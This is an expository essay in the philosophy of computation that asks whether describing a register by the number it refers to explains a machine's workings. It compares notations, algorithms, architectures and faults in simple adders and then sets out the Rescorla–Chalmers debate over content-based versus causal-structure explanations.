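# Does saying that a register refers to the number two explain how a computing system works?

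## Background: registers, numerals and numbers

A register is a storage place in a machine whose state the machine's own operations can read and change. Suppose register 1 of a small adding circuit consists of three switches, currently set to off, on, off. An engineer can describe this state by saying "register 1 refers to two". Or she can say that the switches are set to off, on, off, that these positions form a binary numeral, and that the circuit adds such numerals column by column from the right. Both descriptions are true of the circuit in this state.

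The short one is a content description, which identifies an internal state by what it refers to, here a number. The long one is the beginning of a mechanistic description. With enough added detail, such as where each wire runs, what happens when a column overflows, and where the result goes, someone could build a working copy from it. The question is whether "register 1 refers to two" explains how the machine works or only what it works on.

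The question comes from the philosophy of mind. People explain one another's behaviour by what their mental states are about. In *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gives the example of people who came to a room because they believed there would be a talk there; the explanation has to mention the talk. Advocates of the computational theory of mind, the view that the mind is itself a computing system, hope to account for such explanations by pointing to computers, whose states have both meanings and ordinary physical causes. Philosophers still disagree about what the meanings contribute, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*. An adding circuit is a good test case because its wiring is fully understood.

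### How a machine can add

In *Interpretational Semantics*, a chapter of his book on mental representation, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1989) asks how a calculator can add when numbers, whatever they are, are not states or events in any physical system. Addition is a function that takes a pair of numbers and gives a number. To explain what makes something an adder is to explain why this function describes it.

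Cummins answers that numerals can be states of a machine even though numbers cannot. A numeral is a symbol that stands for a number. For example, "2", "II" and the binary "010" all stand for the number two. A machine adds by handling numerals, and so it indirectly handles the numbers they stand for.

He separates two relations that the word "adds" runs together. A machine *satisfies* a function when the function's inputs and outputs are literally states of the machine. A calculator satisfies a function from sequences of button presses (clear, 2, plus, 3, equals) to displays. No machine satisfies addition, since addition relates numbers. What a calculator does is *instantiate* addition, which means that it satisfies some other function whose inputs and outputs have pairs of numbers and their sums as interpretations. Cummins draws the two functions as the upper and lower spans of London's Tower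 Bridge. For 2 + 3 = 5 the picture looks like this:

```
numbers:        (2, 3)  ------- addition ------->   5
                  ^                                 ^
                  |  interpretation                 |  interpretation
                  |                                 |
machine:   [C] [2] [+] [3] [=]  -- computation -->  display "5"
```

The lower row contains physical events, each causing the next, and the upper row contains only numbers. The vertical arrows pair the physical states with numbers. The machine is an adder if going along the bottom and then up normally leads to the same number as going up and then along the top. In symbols, where *g* is the function from presses to displays and *I* is the interpretation, *g*(*x*) = *y* exactly when +(*I*(*x*)) = *I*(*y*).

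A numeral can mean one number to its users and stand for another in the machine. Cummins imagines a calculator with mislabelled buttons and crossed display wires, which might show "5" whenever the sum is eight. Anyone reading the display would still take "5" to mean five, but in this calculator it would stand for eight. We find out what the buttons and displays stand for by looking for an interpretation under which the machine's operation matches addition. Cummins concludes that representation in an adding machine consists only in this match, and that in the more important sense the machine represents numbers because it adds, rather than adding because it represents numbers. This is one of several theories of what determines a state's reference.

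He still gives interpretation a role. Suppose an archaeologist digs up a device and knows from documents that it is an adding machine. She can turn its handle and watch its parts move, but until she finds the right interpretation, she sees only one state following another. Once she finds it, she can see the same movements as sums and use the device. She has learned something real about it, though she may still not know how it carries from one column to the next.

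### Vehicles, contents and notations

Philosophers call a state that represents something the *vehicle* and what it represents the *content*. In the three-switch register, the vehicle is off, on, off and the content is the number two. The vehicle is an abstraction from the physics, because voltages drift and a whole range of them counts as "off". The philosopher Frances Egan (2018) therefore puts a middle row of vehicles between the physical states and the numbers in her diagram of an adder. A *realization function* groups physical states into vehicles, and an *interpretation function* assigns the vehicles their contents.

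Two engineers could agree on the vehicle, three switches set to off, on, off, and still disagree about the content, the number those switches stand for. They stand for two if read as binary, but for one in a machine that keeps a tally, where the number is how many switches are on.

The rule that pairs vehicles with numbers is a *notation*. *Relatively Acceptable Notation (2022)*, a paper in the mathematical theory of computability, defines a notation as a one-to-one pairing σ between an infinite set of strings and the natural numbers, so that each string α is a numeral for the number σ(α). For the register, the pairing is finite. Binary notation pairs its eight settings, 000 to 111, with the numbers zero to seven, so σ(010) = 2. On this approach, computation operates only on numerals, and a relation among numbers is computable in a notation if the corresponding relation among numerals is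 computable.

Some philosophers reject that restriction. Michael Rescorla has argued that computing directly with numbers makes sense, and much of the modern dispute comes from his exchange with David Chalmers. The test case is a *numerical register machine*, an abstract machine specified by the numbers its registers represent, without any notation. The philosopher of mathematics Stewart Shapiro replied in *Computing with numbers and other non-syntactic things* (2017) that a computation can operate directly only on strings and similar items, and that computing with numbers requires a notation.

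How easy a number is to work with depends in large part on its notation. The vision scientist David Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book *Vision*, writes thirty-seven as 37, as 100101 and as XXXVII. The Arabic numeral shows how the number breaks down into powers of ten, so a reader can easily see whether a number is a power of ten but not whether it is a power of two. In binary, powers of two are easy to recognize and powers of ten are hard. Addition and multiplication are easy in both systems, but multiplication is very hard in Roman numerals.

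### Algorithms and architectures

An *algorithm* is an explicit, step-by-step procedure for reaching a result. The example circuit uses the school method of addition in binary. To add 010 and 011, it starts with the right-hand column, where 0 and 1 give 1. In the middle column, 1 and 1 give 0, with 1 to carry. In the left-hand column, 0, 0 and the carried 1 give 1. The result is 101, the binary numeral for five. Each step depends only on the digits in one column and any carry.

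Pylyshyn (1984), in *Why "Computing" Requires Symbols*, argued that a machine changes state for physical reasons, never for number-theoretic ones. For a machine to follow a rule about numbers, every difference between numbers that matters to the rule must correspond to a physical difference in the machine, and that physical difference must be what causes the machine's behavior. But Pylyshyn also denied that a list of physical transitions adequately describes a procedure for adding. The general rule of addition has no finite statement of the form "state S leads to state T". One has to state it as a rule for turning one expression made of numerals into another.

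This matters even for machines of fixed size. A list matching every pair of inputs to its output would need 64 entries for a circuit with two three-switch registers, and about 18 billion billion for one with two 32-switch registers. The column rule covers every entry in either list with eight cases, one for each combination of upper digit, lower digit and carry. This is a reason to describe the machine in terms of numerals, but not yet a reason to describe it in terms of numbers, because someone could follow the column rule perfectly without knowing that the 0s and 1s stand for anything.

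The algorithms a machine can run depend on its *architecture*, which consists of its basic operations, its storage and the paths by which it reaches what it has stored. A circuit with no path for a carry cannot run the school method. Register size is also part of the architecture. Pylyshyn observes that register size is not a physical property, because calculators of different construction can share it. It still affects the results. If the example circuit adds 101 and 011, five and three, the correct numeral is 1000, which needs a fourth switch. A circuit that drops the last carry will end at 000. Nobody could predict this result from knowing only that one register referred to five and the other to three.

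### Marr's levels and Pylyshyn's levels

Marr and Pylyshyn each sorted descriptions of this kind into three levels, but their levels do not correspond. Marr's top level, which he called *computational*, covers what a device computes and why. A supermarket cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers require of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. The middle level covers the notation for inputs and outputs and the algorithm that turns inputs into outputs. The bottom level is the physical device. A child adding with a pencil may be using the same algorithm as the cash register, in very different materials.

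Pylyshyn's levels are semantic, symbolic and physical. Kersten, West and Brook's *Leveling the Field* contrasts them with Marr's levels, which answer different types of question, whereas Pylyshyn's are meant to capture different regularities, some of which can be expressed in only one vocabulary. Pylyshyn illustrates his levels with a desk calculator. If its printing is faint, the explanation is electrical or mechanical. If it takes longer to compute the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, but takes the same time to add numbers of any size, the explanation lies in its algorithms, at the symbolic level. If the last digit of an answer is off by one, the cause is the size of the registers and the way the machine handles numerals that do not fit. These are features of its architecture, which Pylyshyn places between the symbolic and physical levels. Proving that the calculator really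 does compute logarithms requires the semantic level, because the proof has to connect the program with a mathematical function, and so with the numbers that its symbols represent.

"Register 1 refers to two" plainly belongs to Pylyshyn's semantic level, but its place in Marr's scheme is much less clear. One could put it at the top, beside addition, and Bechtel and Shagrir's reading of Marr in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (2015) encourages this. On their reading, the top level specifies that the inputs and outputs represent numbers, while the choice between Arabic, Roman and binary numerals belongs one level down. In the blog post *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini points out that one can state the top level over numbers or over numerals, and complains that Marr moved between the two according to his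 needs. A top level stated over numerals ("given 010 and 011, produce 101") does not mention the number two.

Descriptions of registers in the middle of a calculation are also hard to assign to one of Marr's levels. His top level relates inputs to outputs and omits the steps between them, while his middle level covers both the steps and the notation. Suppose that a cash register adds prices of 2, 3 and 4 and keeps a running total. "The total now refers to five" describes an intermediate step but omits the notation. A content description of a running machine can therefore be more detailed than "it adds" and less detailed than an algorithm with its notation fixed.

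Piccinini also doubts that Marr's two lower levels can be cleanly separated. Not every algorithm runs on every machine, so an investigator must know something about a machine's components and how they fit together to tell which algorithm it is running. If he is right, a full mechanistic description has to specify notation, algorithm and architecture together.

For a circuit that someone designed, the engineer can usually supply both the content description and the mechanism. In an artificial neural network, by contrast, training adjusts the internal numerical settings and nobody chooses a notation. Researchers attach contents afterwards to the network's *activations*, the lists of numbers that parts of it produce for a given input. Egan counts patterns of activation as possible vehicles, and Shagrir calls this sensible in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*. A researcher may therefore be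 able to report that some pattern refers to two before anyone knows the notation it belongs to or the algorithm that uses it.

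## What a description by reference says, and what it leaves open

"Register 1 refers to two" describes a machine at a single moment. It gives no basis for predicting what the machine will do next, because that depends on which operations the machine has and the order in which it applies them. One can supply this information and still talk only about numbers. For example, the numerical register machine's states and instructions are both defined using only numbers.

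### An addition program without a notation

Lectures at the University of Cambridge define a register machine as a finite set of registers, each able to store any natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), together with a finite list of labelled instructions. An instruction can take one of these forms:

- Add one to the number in a given register, then go to a given label.
- If the number in a given register is above zero, subtract one from it and go to one label; if it is zero, go to another.
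- Halt.

A switch cannot literally hold a number, so "the number in register 1" has to be short for "the number that the state of register 1 refers to".

The program below adds the number in register 2 to the number in register 1. As long as register 2 is not zero, the machine subtracts one from it and adds one to register 1.

```
A:  if register 2 is above zero, subtract one from it and go to B;
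    if it is zero, go to C
B:  add one to register 1 and go to A
C:  halt
```

Suppose register 1 starts at two and register 2 at three. Three passes through A and B take the registers from (2, 3) to (3, 2), then (4, 1), then (5, 0). The machine returns to A with register 2 at zero, so it goes to C and halts with five in register 1.

An engineer who knew only the program and the starting numbers could predict that register 1 will go through three and then four to reach five in three passes, and that the two numbers will add up to five at the start of every pass. She could also predict that 3 + 2 will take two passes where 2 + 3 takes three, and that the starting number in register 2 will be gone at the end, so anyone who needs it later must copy it first. In general, from starting numbers *a* and *b*, the registers refer to *a* + *k* and *b* − *k* after *k* passes, and the machine halts after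 *b* passes.

Rescorla's *A Theory of Computational Implementation* gives conditions under which such a description is true of a physical machine. The machine must be able to enter each state in the model, and from each state it must reliably move to the next one the instructions prescribe, even if it never actually enters that state. For example, if someone pauses the addition after two passes, when register 2 refers to one, and sets register 2 to four, the machine should finish with eight.

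Rescorla also points out that a model can be accurate without being complete. A program in a high-level programming language can describe a desktop computer correctly without specifying its circuits. The addition program likewise leaves open how a register's state stands for a number, what physically happens when the machine adds one, and where the registers are. We can change these details one at a time to find out how much each matters.

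### The same program in three notations

The simplest notation is unary, a tally of strokes in a row of cells. The machine adds one by writing a stroke in the first empty cell, subtracts one by erasing the last stroke, and tests for zero by checking whether the first cell is empty.

In binary, adding one takes more work. The machine starts at the right-hand switch and moves left, turning off each switch until it reaches one that is already off. It turns that switch on and stops. Going from 010 to 011 changes one switch, but going from 011 to 100 changes all three. To subtract one, the machine turns on each switch until it reaches one that is already on, and turns that one off. To test for zero, it has to check every switch. Adding one in binary involves carrying, even though the register program contains no instruction to carry.

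A residue notation writes a number as its remainders on division by several fixed numbers, here three and five. Two leaves a remainder of two each time, so its numeral is (2, 2). Three is (0, 3) and five is (2, 0). Because three and five have no common factor, every number from 0 to 14 has a different pair. We can picture the register as two dials, one with three positions and one with five. To add one, the machine turns both dials forward one position, and a dial in its last position returns to 0. Neither dial affects the other, so nothing carries. The test for zero must check both dials. Register 2 starts at three, or (0, 3), so a circuit that checked only the three-position dial would treat it as empty from the start and halt with the answer two.

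Register 1 goes through these states during the addition of two and three:

| | Number | Unary | Binary | Residues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | // | 010 | (2, 2) |
| After pass 1 | 3 | /// | 011 | (0, 3) |
| After pass 2 | 4 | //// | 100 | (1, 4) |
| After pass 3 | 5 | ///// | 101 | (2, 0) |

The three machines represent the same numbers but undergo different physical changes. The unary machine changes one cell on each pass. The binary machine changes one switch, then three, then one. The residue machine always turns two dials. As Rescorla observes, the instruction "add 1" doesn't specify a notation, whereas an instruction to replace one decimal numeral with the next does. All three machines carry out "add 1", though none of them contains a decimal numeral.

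The notations also differ in which other questions about a number are easy to answer, as Marr observed of decimal and binary numerals. A machine can test whether a binary number is even by checking only the last switch. With the two dials, it would have to check both, though it would need only one to test for divisibility by three or by five. Comparing sizes is easy in unary, where the larger number has the longer row, but awkward in residues. Nine is (0, 4) and ten is (1, 0), so comparing one dial at a time does not show that ten is larger.

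So far the mechanism has varied while the numbers stayed fixed, but the reverse is also possible. *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability* (Rescorla 2007) describes a machine that doubles the number of strokes it receives. If *n* strokes stand for *n*, the machine computes 2*n*. Some textbooks let *n* + 1 strokes stand for *n*, so that zero has a visible numeral, and the same machine then computes 2*n* + 1. Others use the extra stroke for inputs but not for outputs, in which case it computes 2*n* + 2. Someone who knows exactly what the machine does to strokes still needs to know the notation to tell which function of numbers it computes.

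Rescorla also constructs much stranger notations. In one, X is a set of numbers with infinitely many numbers in it and infinitely many outside it. Rows with an even number of strokes stand, in order, for the members of X, and rows with an odd number of strokes stand for the other numbers. A machine can then tell whether a number belongs to X by checking whether its row is even or odd. This works even if no ordinary program could tell which numbers belong to X, because the notation already contains the answer.

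The register machine rules out such notations, although its definition doesn't specify a notation. Suppose no mechanical procedure can decide which numbers belong to X, but some mechanism can add one in the strange notation. To find out whether seven belongs to X, we could start with the numeral for zero, run the mechanism seven times, and check whether the resulting row is even or odd. That would be a mechanical procedure for deciding X, which contradicts the assumption, so no mechanism can add one in this notation. A machine with "add one" among its basic instructions needs a notation in which adding one is mechanically possible.

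This restriction does not apply to a register of fixed size, because a finite list of transitions is always enough. There are 40,320 ways to pair the eight settings of a three-switch register with the numbers zero to seven, and an engineer could build a circuit that adds one under any of these pairings. "Register 1 refers to two" could therefore be true whichever of the eight settings the register is in.

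### A loop or columns

The circuit could keep the binary notation but replace the loop with the school method of column addition. Adding 2 + 3 takes three passes of the loop or three columns of the school method. The methods differ more for larger numbers, because the loop needs as many passes as the number in register 2, while the school method needs as many columns as the numerals have digits. To add a million to a million, the loop takes a million passes and the school method takes twenty columns. If both numbers double, the loop needs twice as many passes, and the school method needs one more column.

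Suppose each pass of the loop and each column of the school method takes a millionth of a second. With 32-switch registers, the loop could take about 72 minutes to add the largest number that fits in register 2, while the school method would take 32 millionths of a second. The loop's time, unlike the school method's, also depends on the order of the numbers. It needs three passes to compute a million plus three, but a million passes to compute three plus a million. Someone could therefore find out which algorithm a sealed machine was running by timing it, much as Pylyshyn used calculation times to learn about the algorithms of his desk calculator.

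The intermediate states differ too. Suppose the column adder writes each new digit over the old one in register 1. Adding 011 to 010, it takes register 1 through these states:

```
start                  010    (two)
after right column     011    (three)
after middle column    001    (one), with a carry
after left column      101    (five)
```

Register 1 holds two, three, one and then five, which makes no sense as a running total because it leaves out the carry. After the middle column is added, register 1 holds one, and a separate switch holds a carry into the left-hand column, where a 1 is worth four, so the total is five. At every stage, the number in register 1, the value of the carry and the value of the digits still to be processed in register 2 add up to five.

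This is still a description in terms of numbers, but it has to assign numbers to single switches. When the carry switch is on, it stands for two after the right-hand column and for four after the middle one. To write this content description, an engineer must already know that the notation is binary and that the circuit works from right to left. Writing the addition program for the numerical register machine doesn't require this knowledge, but the program could not express the school method directly because its instructions apply to whole numbers, not digits.

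Notation also limits the choice of algorithm. Residue numerals have no columns to carry between, so a fast residue adder can turn both dials of register 1 at the same time, each forward by the amount on the matching dial of register 2. To add (2, 2) and (0, 3), the numerals for two and three, the three-position dial stays at 2 and the five-position dial moves three places from 2 to 0. The result is (2, 0), the numeral for five.

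### One adder or several

Adding in binary by the school method requires a unit that takes two digits and a carry and produces a digit and a new carry. One possible architecture has a single unit. The registers feed it one pair of digits at a time, and a switch stores the carry until the next pair arrives. Another architecture has a unit for every column, and a wire takes the carry from each unit to the unit on its left. Both architectures use the same notation and the same column rule.

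The serial machine takes 32 steps to add any two 32-digit numerals. In the parallel machine, all the digits arrive at once, and the circuit settles when the last carry has finished travelling. Adding one to eight (1000 and 0001) produces no carry, while adding one to seven (0111 and 0001) sends a carry through three columns. The parallel machine can therefore finish 8 + 1 sooner than 7 + 1. Engineers often make the rest of the machine wait for the slowest possible case, which hides the difference from outside.

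How a machine reaches its storage also matters. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, keeps its memory on a single tape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it must pass through all the locations between one cell and another, whereas modern computers can go directly to any memory location. The addition loop goes back and forth between its registers on every pass, so if they were a thousand cells apart on a tape, each pass would need about two thousand extra moves.

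An engineer can also either wire the addition program into the machine or store it in memory. The University of Cambridge lectures describe a universal register machine, which can run any register program. One of its registers holds a number that codes the program. Another holds a number that codes a list of the contents of all the registers the program uses. The machine fetches and decodes an instruction, copies the relevant item from the list, changes it, and puts the list back together.

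When the universal machine runs the addition program, the program's register 1 is an item in a coded list, not one of the machine's own registers. "Register 1 refers to two" is true because decoding that item yields two. Nobody could find a part of the machine that was in the state for two and in no other state. Rescorla argues that the ordinary use of register machines leaves open whether a "memory register" is a fixed physical place or a virtual location whose physical place changes during the run. Either reading can suit an engineer's purposes.

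In a machine with a stored program, a register can also refer to two as the code of an operation rather than as a number to add. In the Cambridge coding, "add one to register *i*" has the code 2*i*, and "subtract one from register *i*" has the code 2*i* + 1, so "add one to register 1" is operation 2. The universal machine's register for the code of the current operation therefore refers to two whenever the machine is about to add one to register 1. If we know only that some register refers to two, we cannot tell whether two is a quantity or a command.

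Architecture also affects what neural networks learn about numbers. Grant (2025) reports in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* that recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from one input to the next, can develop variables for numbers, while shallow transformers learn very different solutions.

### What each machine gets wrong

As long as everything works and the numbers are small, all these machines output 5 for 2 + 3, but their outputs differ when something breaks.

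Suppose someone cuts the carry line in the binary column adder. The right-hand and middle columns still give 1 and 0, but the carry no longer reaches the left-hand column, which has only 0 and 0 to add. The result is 001, so the machine has added two and three and got one. The engineer can predict which other sums will go wrong. The damaged circuit gives the right answer exactly when no column contains two 1s, which is true of 27 of the 64 possible pairs of three-digit numerals. For example, it still gets 2 + 5 right (010 and 101 give 111), but it gives 0 for 1 + 1.

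The same kind of damage has a different effect on the binary loop. Without a carry, "add one" can change only the right-hand switch, so register 1 goes from 010 to 011, back to 010, and then to 011 again. If subtraction still works, the loop stops after three passes with the answer three.

The effect of a break in the carry path depends on the adder's architecture. The serial adder has one carry path, so a break in it loses every carry. In the parallel adder, a break in the wire between the right-hand and middle columns doesn't affect 2 + 3, because the right-hand column produces no carry in that sum.

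In the residue machine, the equivalent of a local fault is a fault in one channel, the parts that handle one of the two remainders. Suppose the five-position dial of register 1 sticks at 2. Adding two and three now gives (2, 2), the numeral for two. This is wrong, but it has the same remainder as five when divided by three, because the three-position dial is unaffected. Wherever the five-position dial ends up, the answer will be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14, so any error will be a multiple of three.

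| Machine | Fault | Answer to 2 + 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary columns, one adder | carry path broken | 1 |
| Binary columns, one adder per column | carry wire from right to middle broken | 5 |
| Binary loop | no carry inside "add one" | 3 |
| Residues | five-position dial of register 1 stuck at 2 | 2 |
| Unary loop | one stroke lost from register 1 | 4 |

For the residue machine, the effect of a fault also depends on the algorithm. If the five-position dial of register 2 sticks at 3 while the machine is running the loop, register 2 will never reach (0, 0), and the machine will keep adding one to register 1 forever. The faster method adds the dials directly, so this fault cannot stop the machine from finishing.

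None of these predictions follows from the statement that the registers referred to two and three, or from the addition program. Afterward, someone could describe the broken machines in terms of numbers. For example, the column adder without its carries falls short of the true sum by twice the total value of the columns in which both numerals have a 1. But this description refers to columns, and nobody would have found it without knowing the notation and the path of the carry.

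### When the numbers no longer fit

Overflow produces errors even in machines that have no faults. A real register has a largest number it can hold, and what happens past that number depends on the notation and on how the register is built. Overflow cannot occur in the abstract machine. Gao's *Unlimited Register Machine*, a set of lecture slides on the model introduced by Shepherdson and Sturgis, lists unlimited input size and unlimited working space among the model's features.

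A three-switch binary register that drops its last carry goes from seven back to zero, so it ends at 000 for five plus three. The pair of dials gives the right answer, eight, because it returns to zero only after fourteen. The dials fail on sums above fourteen. For example, nine is (0, 4) and eight is (2, 3), but adding them gives (2, 2), which is two instead of seventeen.

A unary register does not return to zero when it overflows. If it has seven cells and all are full, the machine might ignore the next stroke, so five plus three gives seven. Or it might write the stroke in the next cell. If that is the first cell of register 2, the loop never ends, because each time the machine removes the last stroke from register 2, it puts a new one back.

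Notation also determines how many numbers a given amount of hardware can represent. Eight unary cells can represent the numbers from 0 to 8. Eight switches arranged as one ring of three and one ring of five, with a single switch on in each ring, can represent 0 to 14. Eight binary switches can represent 0 to 255.

Strictly speaking, then, the addition program as first stated isn't true of any physical machine with finite storage. Rescorla accepts this. On his account, a system carries out an abstract computation only if the description is accurate, and a model with unlimited memory is an idealization, like a frictionless surface in physics. He suggests using a modified register machine with a large but finite memory, whose states we can still identify by the numbers they represent.

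We can easily repair the description of the binary machine by replacing "add one" with "add one, unless the number is seven, in which case go to zero". This instruction is still about numbers and omits the notation, and it predicts overflow correctly. A content description can therefore include a machine's limits. But the limit is seven because the machine has three switches, and an engineer who knew only the numbers would have to discover it by running the machine until it overflowed.

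### Degrees of content description

A description of a machine by reference can include its algorithm, because content descriptions vary in detail. The least detailed gives only inputs and outputs, for example that the machine produces five from two and three. That description is true of every intact machine described above, whether it loops or uses columns.

A more detailed description also gives the numbers in between. These distinguish the loop, where register 1 goes through two, three, four and five, from the column adder, where it goes through two, three, one and five. They can also distinguish programs written for the same register machine. The University of Cambridge lectures note that many register machines may compute the same function. Another addition program, for example, might move the contents of register 1 into a third register one unit at a time, then do the same with register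 2. For 2 + 3, it makes five passes instead of three, and the third register counts up from zero.

A record of intermediate numbers covers only the recorded run. A machine that always counted from two to five, whatever was in register 2, could produce the same numbers in register 1. The full program covers every pair of starting numbers and what would happen if someone changed a register halfway through. It specifies an algorithm: when to test, subtract, add and stop.

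However, such a description specifies the algorithm only down to its basic instructions. Rescorla discusses a textbook register machine that uses Euclid's method to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One of its basic operations is finding the remainder when one number is divided by another. Given 115 and 20, it replaces them with 20 and the remainder 15, then with 15 and 5, then with 5 and 0, and the answer is 5. The program determines this sequence, but not how the machine finds each remainder. One machine might subtract 20 from 115 five times, while another might use long division in binary. The two machines would run the same program but use different algorithms to find the remainders.

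The addition program has the same feature on a smaller scale. "Add one" is a single instruction, but in binary it is a short procedure that involves carrying. If the machine had "add register 2 to register 1" as a basic instruction, the whole program would shrink to that instruction and a halt, and we would learn hardly more from it than from the description by inputs and outputs. How much we learn about the algorithm from a content description therefore depends on how small its basic operations are. However small they are, the description does not specify the notation or the errors that depend on it. Rescorla and Chalmers disagree about whether a description with these gaps can explain how the machine works.

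## Whether a description by reference is an explanation: Rescorla and Chalmers

David Chalmers wrote *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* in 1993, but most of it was unpublished until the *Journal of Cognitive Science* published it almost two decades later. The journal also published commentaries by Rescorla and other philosophers, and a reply from Chalmers. Chalmers (2012) argues that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind, and that computation provides a general framework for explaining cognitive processes and behaviour. His definition of computation doesn't mention content, so an explanation of the kind he has in mind would leave out the fact that register 1 refers to two.

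### Computation as causal organization

The definition has to answer the philosopher John Searle's argument that any object carries out any computation under a suitable interpretation. Searle said, for example, that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Egan points out in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science* that if every physical system implements every computation, a computational "explanation" of cognition is trivial.

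Chalmers answers that a system implements a computation only if the causal structure of the system mirrors the formal structure of the computation. To check this, an investigator sorts the system's physical states into types and pairs each formal state with one type. If the computation has a rule that leads from state S to state T, then being in a physical state of the type paired with S must reliably cause the system to enter a state of the type paired with T. Relabeling the states a wall happened to pass through this morning does not show that the wall meets this condition.

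The simplest computations Chalmers considers are *finite-state automata*. Each consists of a list of states, inputs and outputs, with a rule for every combination of state and input. For example, a three-switch binary register might have a circuit that adds one at every tick of a clock and goes from seven back to zero. As a finite-state automaton, it has eight states, S0 to S7, each of which leads to the next, with S7 leading back to S0. A dial with eight positions that turns one place at every tick also implements this automaton, although it has no switches and doesn't carry digits.

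Chalmers therefore prefers a more detailed kind of model, the *combinatorial-state automaton*. Its state is a list of components, each with its own possible values and its own rule for how its next value depends on the whole list and on any input. Each component must correspond to an independent part of the physical system, normally a separate region of it. The register has three components, left, middle and right, and each can have the value P or Q:

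```
right:   always changes
middle:  changes if right is Q; otherwise stays the same
left:    changes if middle and right are both Q; otherwise stays the same
```

The automaton goes from PQP to PQQ and then to QPP. If P is a switch that is off and Q is one that is on, these are the binary numerals 010, 011 and 100. The dial has only one moving part, so it doesn't implement this automaton.

A larger automaton is much harder to implement. One with a thousand components of ten values each has 10^1000 possible states, and a system that implements it must be disposed to make the right transition from every one of them. Chalmers sees no reason to think that a wall would meet this condition. He accepts that every system implements some very simple computations and that a single computer implements many at once. His argument requires only that no system implements every computation.

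The rules for left, middle and right do not mention numbers or determine which numbers the switches stand for. Suppose someone treats a switch that is off as a 1 and a switch that is on as a 0. The states 010, 011 and 100 now stand for five, four and three, so the circuit counts down instead of up. The circuit itself has not changed, and the same combinatorial-state automaton describes it under either reading. This kind of description specifies the mechanism in detail but not what its states refer to, whereas "add one" specifies a operation on numbers that many different mechanisms could carry out.

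### Models that include content

Rescorla's commentary, *How to Integrate Representation into Computational Modeling, and Why We Should* (2012), objects that Chalmers's definition leaves out models that scientists use. Rescorla calls a computational model *semantically indeterminate* if it identifies its states without settling what they represent, as the rules for P and Q do. He calls it *semantically permeated* if it identifies them at least partly by what they represent. In a semantically permeated model of the register, referring to two is part of what defines the state. If the same switches came to refer to five, the register would be in a different state in the model.

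Rescorla rejects the assumption, which many philosophers have made, that a computer responds only to the form of its symbols and that their meaning belongs to an interpretation added from outside. In the 3:16 AM interview *Bayesian Models*, he calls this an "ungrounded philosophical dogma". As part of his evidence, he points out that the first register machine in the published literature, which Shepherdson and Sturgis described in 1961, already had the instruction to add 1 to the number in a register. The instruction concerns a number, and the machine's designers did not first define it over digits.

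Functional programs are another of his examples. A functional program defines a function by equations instead of listing commands that change registers. One could define addition like this:

```
add(a, b) = a                      if b is zero
add(a, b) = add(a + 1, b − 1)      otherwise
```

To find add(2, 3), one replaces it with add(3, 2), then add(4, 1), then add(5, 0), which is 5. The register program goes through the same numbers in its loop. Like the program, the equations don't specify a notation, but someone could also read them as rules for rewriting numerals. Rescorla's earlier conclusion, as he describes it in *From Ockham to Turing*, is that register machines and the lambda calculus, the mathematical system behind functional programming, are *hospitable* to definitions in terms of content. This shows that computer science permits semantically permeated models, but not that it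 requires them.

His evidence from psychology concerns explanation more directly. The senses receive noisy and ambiguous signals, and Bayesian models treat perception as an inference from those signals to their causes. Colombo and Series describe the idea as a nervous system that encodes probabilistic models and updates them as sensory information arrives. Suppose someone both sees and feels a block and has to judge its width. If the errors of the two senses are independent and follow bell curves, and no width is more likely than another beforehand, the best estimate is

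```
width = (v/s² + h/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)
```

Here *v* is the width according to sight, *h* is the width according to touch, and *s* and *t* are the typical sizes of their errors. If sight gives 54 millimetres with a typical error of 1, and touch gives 58 millimetres with a typical error of 2, then sight gets four times the weight of touch and the estimate is 54.8 millimetres. If fog or dim light raises the error of sight to 2, the estimate rises to 56. The model predicts when a person will rely more on touch, and it does so only in terms of what her internal states represent, namely widths and how far to trust them, without describing her neurons.

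Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, says that models of this kind have illuminated perception, motor control and navigation. Orlandi, in *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, does not accept the lesson he draws from them. She argues that Bayesian approaches do not solve the problem of how the visual system recovers the causes of its input, and that they do not support the view that perception is a construction by the mind. But if the models do explain judgements of width, some good scientific explanations identify internal states by content.

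Rescorla then asks why anyone should want a level of explanation between content and neurons. Physiologists explain digestion by acid, enzymes and the muscles of the stomach. They do not also describe its *causal topology*, the pattern of causes and effects among the parts of the gut, whatever those parts are made of. If digestion needs no such level, he sees no reason to expect one for perception.

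In his later work Rescorla restricts this claim to "many" core mental computations, which he says leave nothing formal worth studying once their content is removed. He gives *dead reckoning*, in which an animal tracks its position from its own movements, as an exception. He thinks current science describes some invertebrate dead reckoning in non-representational terms, and that a formal description may suit those cases better.

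The argument from digestion is also weaker for an adding circuit than for a brain. Psychologists may not yet have a useful description between the width of a block and the firing of neurons, but engineers have one between "add one" and the voltages in a circuit. They describe adders in terms of switches, columns and carries, and could not design or repair them without this description.

### A recipe for a working copy

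Chalmers replied in *The Varieties of Computation* (2012). His argument starts from the standard that a full mechanistic explanation of how a system does something provides a recipe for building another system that works in the same way.

He argues that a representational explanation is not fully mechanistic by this standard. To build a visual system, someone who knows only that it weights sight and touch by their reliability would still need to know which parts to use, what states they can be in and how one state brings about the next.

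A computational explanation, in Chalmers's sense, provides a recipe for building a working copy of a system. A combinatorial-state automaton specifies the components, their values and how each depends on the others. The builder can use any material that behaves accordingly. An explanation in terms of neurons would also be a recipe, but it would specify materials that a working copy could do without. Chalmers concludes that computational explanation is the most abstract level of explanation that still provides a recipe. This is why it has a place alongside explanations in terms of content and neurons.

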